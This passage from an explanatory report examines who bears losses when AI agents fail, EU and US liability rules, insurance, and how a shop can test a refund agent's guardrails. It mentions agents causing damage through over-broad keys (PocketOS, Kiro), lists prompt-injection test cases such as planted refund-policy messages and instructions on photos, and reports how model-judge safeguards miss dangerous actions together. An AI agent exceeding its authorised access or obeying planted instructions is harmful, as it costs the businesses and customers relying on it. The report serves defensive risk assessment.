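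These duties don't apply yet. They were due on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, which covers quality management for companies that supply AI systems.

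The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes what deployers will have to do. They must use the system according to its instructions, have competent people oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report risks and incidents to the authorities and to the provider (the company that develops the system), and tell people when the system is used to help make decisions about them. VDE, a German technology association, points out that banks and insurers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before some uses, such as credit checks.

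A vendor's assurance can't discharge these duties, because most of them concern the deployer's own staff and conduct. The article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. A vendor can train the chain's credit manager, but only the chain can give the manager authority to overrule the agent. The article also leaves the deployer's other legal obligations in place.

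The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the evidence a deployer should hold, including the reviewer's name, what the reviewer may decide, what triggers an intervention, whom to alert next, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Many companies instead show an organizational chart, which the association says "is not an oversight control". A vendor's page about guardrails would be no better, since it can't include the name of the person at the deploying company who will step in.

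The duty to follow instructions could also make a vendor's documentation more important than its advertising. *Article 26*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to take technical and organizational measures to ensure that they use the system as the provider instructs. If the instructions require a person to confirm every refusal of credit, a deployer that skips this step because the vendor advertised "autonomous decisions" is breaching that duty. Whether the vendor misled the deployer is a separate dispute.

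The AI Act doesn't fully settle who compensates whom. The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. The Act may therefore require a European furniture chain to supervise the agent, while national law and the contract decide whether the chain can recover anything.

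### American proposals on developers' liability

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new AI regulation (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But courts have decided few cases about harm caused by agents, and legal experts told Eastland that existing law on cybersecurity and defective products might not be strong enough. It is unclear how careful a developer has to be and how much blame falls on the user who instructed the agent.

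American courts often leave purely financial losses to contract law and reserve product liability for injuries and damaged property. If a refund agent gives away $240,000, the loss is purely financial, so the chain could again be limited to its contract's one-year cap.

Several bills would change who can sue whom. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican released as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this liability regime "ambitious" and rates the bill as the strongest of three on advanced AI. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and with one Republican supporter, the bill is far from having a majority. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, wants a law under which "Americans' safety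 never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The words "third parties" limit how much this would help a deployer. If an agent broke into another company's computers, that company would be a third party and could claim from the developer. But the furniture chain chose the agent and signed a contract for it, so the rule probably wouldn't cover its loss from overpaid refunds. The bill is also about frontier models, the most advanced ones, so a vendor that builds a refund agent on somebody else's model might not count as the developer.

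Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had described the plan as holding developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal product liability framework for AI. Its findings, published on congress.wiki, include a warning that unpredictable liability particularly endangers small businesses.

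The RISE Act of 2025 took nearly the opposite approach. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and tested their models. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the models would have stayed liable to their clients. According to VentureBeat, the protection would not have covered fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A vendor that knowingly exaggerated its guardrail could therefore have lost the protection. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose team advised on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill but noted that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability.

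Protecting guardrail vendors from liability in exchange for disclosing their test results has some appeal, because buyers badly need those results. But if a vendor honestly reported a 20% failure rate and the guardrail then failed, the deployer would have nobody to claim from. It would at least have known the risk when it decided what the agent could do.

### What insurance could cover

Insurance could pay some of the $210,000 that the cap leaves the chain to cover, if the policy covers this kind of loss. A policy written for break-ins may not apply, because the agent used a valid key. A theft policy may not apply either, because the customers who received too much money didn't steal it. Liability insurance pays when somebody else makes a claim against the chain, but here the chain has lost its own money. An insurer can also explicitly exclude losses caused by AI.

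A dedicated policy for agents could close these gaps, at a price. Suppose the chain buys one that pays up to $100,000 after the chain bears the first $25,000. The vendor has paid $30,000, which leaves $210,000. The policy pays its full $100,000, and the chain bears the other $110,000.

An insurer may require evidence about the agent before it sells such a policy, as AIUC does with its AIUC-1 certificate. The chain should ask whether the policy still applies if it later gives the agent more authority.

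Insurance can also lead to the behaviour that the licensing effect describes. A manager who believes that the insurer will pay may give the agent broader access. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers try to limit it by making the customer pay part of each loss. Under the chain's policy, the chain pays the first $25,000.

### Should the vendor or the deployer pay?

The first argument for making the vendor pay is that it can see failures across all its customers and correct a fault once for everybody, while each deployer sees only its own failures. Having to pay when their guardrails fail would also give vendors a strong reason to advertise them accurately. Hawley compares agents to other products and says that when a recklessly made one causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

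Ohm would go further and make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. This might discourage useful products. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI on catastrophic risks and a California safety bill responds that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and that it would lead them to ask what makes a system safe instead of which compliance requirements they have to meet.

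That answer is good but incomplete, because a developer bears the harm while its customers receive most of the benefit. Suppose that each month an agent is worth $100 to a shop, sells for $20 and causes $30 of harm. The benefit exceeds the harm, yet a strictly liable developer would lose $10 a month before its other costs. The developer could raise the price to $60, and the shop would still gain. So strict liability threatens useful products mainly where developers can't raise their prices enough, for instance because a foreign competitor escapes liability.

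The argument for making the deployer pay is that it has more control over the risk. It knows its own prices, which files contain old keys and how many refunds are normal on a Monday, while the vendor doesn't. It can often prevent a large loss with one simple rule. Neither PocketOS's token nor the permissions that Amazon's engineers had given Kiro were part of the model. If the vendor paid for every loss, a deployer would also have less reason to spend a day restricting what a key can access.

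Neither case is convincing for every loss, and Hawley's division between design and deployment is a sensible start. For guardrail claims, who pays should also depend on what the vendor promised. If the vendor said that its software enforced a refund limit and it didn't, the vendor should pay, and a liability cap of one year's fees is too low to make it careful. But a deployer that let an agent issue unlimited refunds because the vendor supplied a filter for abusive language should bear the loss itself, since the vendor never said the filter would limit refunds.

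Deciding who should pay is hardest when a product page suggests protection that the engineering documentation rules out. If a small shop bought the agent online, the vendor should bear most of the loss, because the shop is in much the same position as Moffatt, who didn't have to check Air Canada's chatbot against the rest of its website. A bank with its own security team is in a different position, because reading the documentation is part of that team's job.

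## Testing whether a claim justifies the access

A deployer usually bears most of a large loss, so it has good reason to check a guardrail claim before giving an agent a live key. The vendor knows what its guardrail does, but only the deployer can find out what the key would let the agent do in the deployer's systems. The procedure below therefore examines the key first and then the claim, using the furniture shop's refund agent as the example.

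### List what the key allows

OpenAI advises security teams to look for an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. To find it, the team has to list every action the agent's key permits, including those the agent has no reason to take.

A credential can permit much more than the agent's task requires. Stripe, a payment company, gives each account holder a secret key that allows any action in the account, including creating charges, issuing refunds, reading customer data and triggering payouts, according to its *Restricted API keys*. A shop that gives an agent this key to refund broken lamps also lets the agent move money out of the account.

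Stripe recommends giving agents a restricted key, which lets the customer set access to each type of resource to "none", "read" or "write". One permission can still cover several actions. According to Stripe's *API permissions reference*, permission to change customer records also covers deleting customers and adjusting their balances. If the shop grants that permission so the agent can correct a phone number, deletions and balance changes belong on the list too.

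The shop should also look for harmful combinations of permissions. OpenAI points out that an agent that can both read sensitive data and message outsiders can disclose that data, even if the shop has a good reason for each permission.

### Match each harm to a named safeguard

For each harmful action, the shop writes down which safeguard should stop it, where that safeguard operates, whether it is on, and what evidence there is that it works. The answers to the six questions about a claim's scope supply most of these details. "Vendor guardrails" isn't a useful entry, because nobody can test it. A hypothetical shop's table might look like this partway through the review.

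| Harmful action | Safeguard | Where it operates | Is it on? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding more than the item's price | Price rule | The shop's refund software | Yes | It rejected $600 for the $60 lamp |
| Refunding the wrong order | A program fills in the order number | The harness | Yes | The agent mixed up two orders and the right one was still used |
| Refunding many undamaged items | Daily limit on total refunds | The shop's refund software | Yes | It held in a test, but smaller frauds got through |
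| Promising money the shop doesn't owe | Vendor's policy check | After the model writes an email | It only reports | The vendor's percentage |
| Sending an abusive reply | Vendor's content filter | The model's output | Yes | The vendor's percentage |
| Sending a payout | The key lacks the permission | The payment company | Yes | The attempt returned an error |

The vendor's claims are the only evidence in two of the six rows, and neither row concerns refunds. These claims therefore can't justify letting the agent issue refunds on its own, although the shop's own rules might. The row on promises is the weakest, because its check doesn't block anything. OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

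OpenAI also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A price rule in the refund software applies to every request the software handles, whichever model or tool produced it. The same rule inside one agent's harness would miss refunds from a second agent that the shop connects later.

### Test the safeguards in a copy of the system

Next, the shop tries to cause each harm in a copy of its system, using invented customers and the payment company's test mode. It should decide what counts as a pass before testing, because people are tempted to relax the standard once they have seen the results.

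Most of the test cases should be ordinary mistakes. A customer gives the wrong order number, asks twice for the same refund, or buys two lamps and breaks one. The connection might drop just after the payment company has paid the refund, so the agent never receives the result and tries again. The hostile cases can include a message announcing a new refund policy, a photo of a lamp with instructions written on it, and one person claiming 20 broken lamps under different names.

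The shop should also send the $600 request to the refund software by hand, because a good model may never produce that request during the test, and the shop would then learn nothing about the price rule. The order should include a $540 table as well as the $60 lamp, so that $600 is exactly what the customer paid. The payment company might reject a refund larger than the original payment, but only a rule based on the lamp's own price would stop this one. Finally, the shop should switch off the vendor's filter during a test and see whether the agent's actions stop or continue.

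A price rule should give the same answer each time, so a dozen well-chosen amounts, such as $60, $60.01 and a negative number, can test it fairly thoroughly. A model needs many more cases, and several runs of each, because the same setup can produce different results. Fifty refunds without a mistake don't rule out a substantial error rate, because an agent that gets 5.8% of refunds wrong would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.942⁵⁰). An agent that gets 1% wrong would have about the same chance of handling 300 refunds without a mistake. At that rate, a chain that handles 3,000 refunds a month could still get 30 wrong.

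For a pilot in which clerks approve the refunds, *Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes separating the agent's performance from the clerks' by recording both the agent's success rate before correction and the quality of the results after correction.

### Grant the narrowest access that works

Stripe describes a way to narrow a key's permissions. The customer creates a restricted key with no permissions in a test environment, then adds permissions to match the requests that the old key made successfully. When the software runs with the new key, Stripe returns an error if a permission is still missing. The customer should read the log of the old key's requests critically. If an agent needlessly deleted a customer record last month, matching the new permissions to the log would allow it to do so again.

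Stripe also recommends a separate key for each service. Customers can tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and Stripe's *API keys* uses an agent that processes refunds as an example. The tag may help a reviewer find the key later, but it doesn't restrict the agent. The key's permissions restrict which kinds of action the agent can take but not the size of a refund, so the shop still needs its own rule about amounts.

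Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, suggest three patterns for small and medium-sized companies:

- A read-first agent searches, compares and drafts, but changes nothing.
- A prepare-and-approve agent fills in a refund for an employee to confirm.
- A standard-case agent completes narrowly defined cases alone and passes everything else to a person.

One agent can follow different patterns for different actions. The furniture shop could let its agent refund a single damaged item worth up to $60 when the customer has made no earlier claim, and send all other refunds to a clerk. Since nothing in the table would stop a false promise, the shop could limit the agent to a fixed message stating the amount refunded and have a clerk approve any other email. This is less than the shop originally wanted, but it probably covers a large share of the routine work.

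### Review the access when something changes

The approval should name the model version, tools and permissions that the shop tested, so that a change to any of them leads to a new review. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data. It recommends keeping the new action blocked until the responsible person has reviewed it.

A change of model can be harder to notice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used language models to judge whether agents' proposed actions were dangerous. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, only the model name recorded with each call showed the switch.

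Results can differ greatly between model versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 actions that it should have blocked, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. But Sonnet 4.6 also flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. Yang attributes most of the difference in misses to the version, although the two runs also delivered the tasks differently. The furniture shop should therefore save the model name with every call and repeat its tests when the name changes.

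A review is also a good time to practise stopping the agent. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a working key behind, and that cancelling a key doesn't stop work already under way. The shop therefore needs to be able to end the task and cancel the key.

### How much risk a guardrail removes

A guardrail can pass every test and still cover too little to justify the access. The shop can estimate whether it covers enough from its expected loss, the average amount it would lose per month over a long period.

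For each type of harm, call its share of the expected loss *w*, the guardrail's coverage of it *c*, and the guardrail's catch rate *e*. The guardrail then removes this share of the total:

share removed = w₁c₁e₁ + w₂c₂e₂ + …

Wider access increases exposure, the number of chances for something to go wrong. If a guardrail removes a share *s* of the loss at any given level of exposure, and exposure grows by a factor of *k*, the new loss is *k* × (1 − *s*) times the original. Loss therefore increases overall when *k* is greater than 1 / (1 − *s*).

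Suppose the furniture shop expects to lose $1,000 a month: $300 from harmful messages, $600 from refunds above the item's price and $100 from everything else. The vendor correctly claims that its filter catches 90% of harmful messages, and the shop runs every message through it. The filter removes 0.3 × 1 × 0.9, or 27%, of the expected loss. The shop will still expect to lose more than before if exposure grows to more than about 1.37 times its original level. If the filter's success persuades the shop to give the agent five times as many cases, the expected loss rises to $3,650 a month.

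| Guardrail | Share of loss removed | Growth in exposure that cancels the gain | Loss at five times the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter, checking only half of the harmful messages | 13.5% | 1.16 times | $4,325 |
| The filter, checking all harmful messages | 27% | 1.37 times | $3,650 |
| The filter and a price rule that stops every excessive refund | 87% | 7.7 times | $650 |
| A filter that catches 90% of every harm | 90% | 10 times | $500 |

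A buyer who applies the "90%" figure to everything that could go wrong is assuming the last row, but the second row is the correct one. A simple price rule removes most of the difference between the two.

The calculation also works when the shop removes a safeguard. In the earlier example of a shop that stopped having employees approve refunds, *k* is 10 and the share removed is 50%.

These results depend on several assumptions:

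- All harms grow in proportion to exposure. This is reasonable if the agent handles more refunds of the same kind, but not if the shop raises the limit from $50 to $500, because each mistake can then cost more.
- Wider access adds no new kinds of harm. If the agent also gains the power to change delivery addresses, the shop has to add the expected loss from stolen deliveries.
- Coverage and catch rate stay the same. Attackers may try harder once the agent controls more money, and they will look for the routes that the guardrail doesn't check.
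- Coverage reflects where the losses occur. A guardrail on nine routes out of ten has poor coverage if most of the money leaves by the tenth.
- Catching a harmful event prevents its whole cost, and false alarms cost nothing.

The shop will have to guess some of the inputs, especially the shares, so it should try a range. If harmful messages make up 10% to 50% of the expected loss, the filter offsets a 1.10- to 1.82-fold increase in exposure. The shop doesn't need a more precise estimate to see that the filter alone can't offset a fivefold increase.

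### Safeguards that fail together

Vendors and deployers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions and fail independently, only 1% get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But if the second misses half of the actions that get past the first, 5% get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through.

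Yang tested safeguards on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which the safeguards should have blocked. The safeguards were 174 rules that matched dangerous patterns in the text of an action, and several language models acting as judges.

| Combination | Each one's misses | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
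| The rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two models together let through almost five times as many dangerous actions as the multiplication predicts, while the rules combined with a model came close to the prediction. Using models from different vendors helped little. A possible reason comes from a study of more than 350 language models, cited by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues still recommend using different models, which may help somewhat, but Yang's results favour adding a different kind of check.

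A safeguard's own score also doesn't measure how much it adds to other safeguards. Yang added a pack of rules to the rule set that cut its misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that groups of three language models had missed.

There are good reasons not to treat the 1.3% as a general result. Nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the safeguards. Yang found no clear link between the rules' failures and the models' failures, but could not establish that they were independent. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems, which the rules weren't written for. On test cases from another research team, every safeguard missed most of the dangerous actions, and the rules and models failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

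It is useful to check whether several safeguards could fail for the same reason. PocketOS had safety rules from Cursor as well as its own, but one model read both sets, so a single lapse could defeat both. The furniture shop's price rule checks a number and its filter checks a message, so a forged email is unlikely to get past both. However, if someone enters the lamp's price as $600 in the shop's database, the rule will approve the refund, and so may a clerk who checks the same database.

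### What agent builders think of hard controls

In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 80.8% of agent builders rated hard controls effective. They were rating a package of measures: intercepting tool calls, least privilege, isolated environments and explicit human authorization. A smaller share, 53.9%, rated it effective to hand the maintenance of poorly understood code back to AI, so respondents did not simply approve of everything.

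The 80.8% measures opinion, since respondents rated each practice on a five-point scale from "very ineffective" to "essential". Lyu and colleagues did not compare losses at companies with and without hard controls. Because the question covered four measures at once, a shop can't use the rating to choose between spending money on a better key and on another clerk. Still, the respondents have built agents themselves, and their view agrees with the reasoning above.

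### Access that shrinks when the evidence weakens

Companies usually treat an approval as valid until somebody withdraws it. Several researchers propose instead that an agent's authority should change whenever the evidence supporting it changes.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the most detailed version. The deployer sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority depends on evidence that is still valid and applies to present conditions. For example, the furniture chain might set a ceiling of $200 per refund, based on tests of one model. When the vendor changes the model, those tests no longer apply, so the limit drops to $20 and clerks handle the rest. If the new model passes the tests, the limit returns to $200, but it can't go higher, however good the results are.

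An approved $150 refund might still be in a queue when the agent's refund limit drops. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches that number to every approval. The software that protects the payment rejects the old approval because its number is out of date. Shajari has tested the system only with a simulated trading agent, so its effect on real losses is unknown.

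Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, likewise proposes narrowing an agent's authority as the evidence for it weakens. The deployer would record the assumptions behind each permission and withdraw support from any decision whose assumptions have failed. Dykstra suggests measuring how long this takes. The delay matters for refunds because an agent can issue hundreds before anyone notices that the model has changed.

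Other proposals concern how much evidence to demand. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that the more severe an action is, the more confidence the system needs before the agent may take it alone. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy. The furniture chain might require 300 test refunds before allowing $60 refunds and 3,000 before allowing $200 ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses "justified delegation" to mean the largest set of tasks that an agent has shown it can do competently, within its authority and with a safe way to recover. The paper offers this as a guide to decisions, not as a measurement or certificate.

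A small shop can apply the idea without special software by giving the agent's key an expiry date and renewing the key only after repeating the tests. The shop would still need to watch for changes before that date, and the testing would delay some refunds.

### When relying on the vendor makes sense

The procedure is demanding for a small company. Koch and Wellbrock cite a survey in which German companies named a lack of technical know-how and staff among the main barriers to using AI. Testing is a burden even for specialists. Developers told Lyu and colleagues that building a realistic test environment took a lot of work, and that running the full tests after every change could cost too much.

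Vendors can also observe rare failures that a small company is unlikely to see. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one refund out of 10,000. A company would need to process about 30,000 refunds to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. That would take 50 years for a shop with 50 refunds a month, but less than a day for a vendor with 1,000 customers each handling 3,000 refunds a month. If the vendor publishes its error rate and describes the customers behind it, a small shop would be sensible to use that figure instead of its own 50 cases.

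A shop can reasonably rely on the vendor for error rates that only a large sample can reveal, and test the agent's limits and settings itself. The vendor's scale doesn't help with local facts, such as whether a price rule is on, but the shop can check those in an afternoon.

Refusing access also has drawbacks. Koch and Wellbrock argue that small companies' experts spend too much time searching, copying and documenting. They also cite an OECD survey in which 65% of small and medium-sized companies using generative AI reported better employee performance. The survey is weak evidence about refund agents because the companies judged their own results and the questions covered generative AI in general. Still, the time clerks spend on routine refunds matters, and strict controls can add to it. OpenAI warns that employees may turn to less supervised tools if controls make legitimate work difficult.

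### Weighing the benefit against the loss

An increase in expected loss doesn't settle the decision, because the shop may gain more than it loses. If *L* is the original expected loss, wider access is worthwhile on average when:

extra benefit > L × [k × (1 − share removed) − 1] + extra cost of the safeguards

With only the vendor's filter in place, five times the exposure raises the furniture shop's expected monthly loss by $2,650, from $1,000 to $3,650. If the wider access saves $4,000 a month in wages, the shop comes out $1,350 ahead before paying for the filter. If it saves only $2,000, the shop is $650 worse off. Adding the price rule cuts the expected loss to $650, which is $350 less than the original $1,000. The wider access is then worthwhile even if it saves only $2,000, provided that the safeguards cost less than $2,350 a month.

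The shop should compare several levels of access in this way, since there are usually options between full autonomy and none. The first few hundred routine refunds may bring most of the saving with little of the risk. Reid and colleagues note that an organization may reasonably accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor.

Averages can hide a loss that the shop couldn't survive. Losing $500,000 could close the business, but a one-in-1,000 chance of that each month adds only $500 to the expected monthly loss. The shop should therefore cap the amount the agent can pay out in a day before comparing averages. It should also include losses to other people, such as the time customers spend disputing a wrongly refused refund. Otherwise the calculation will favour access that saves the shop money at its customers' expense.
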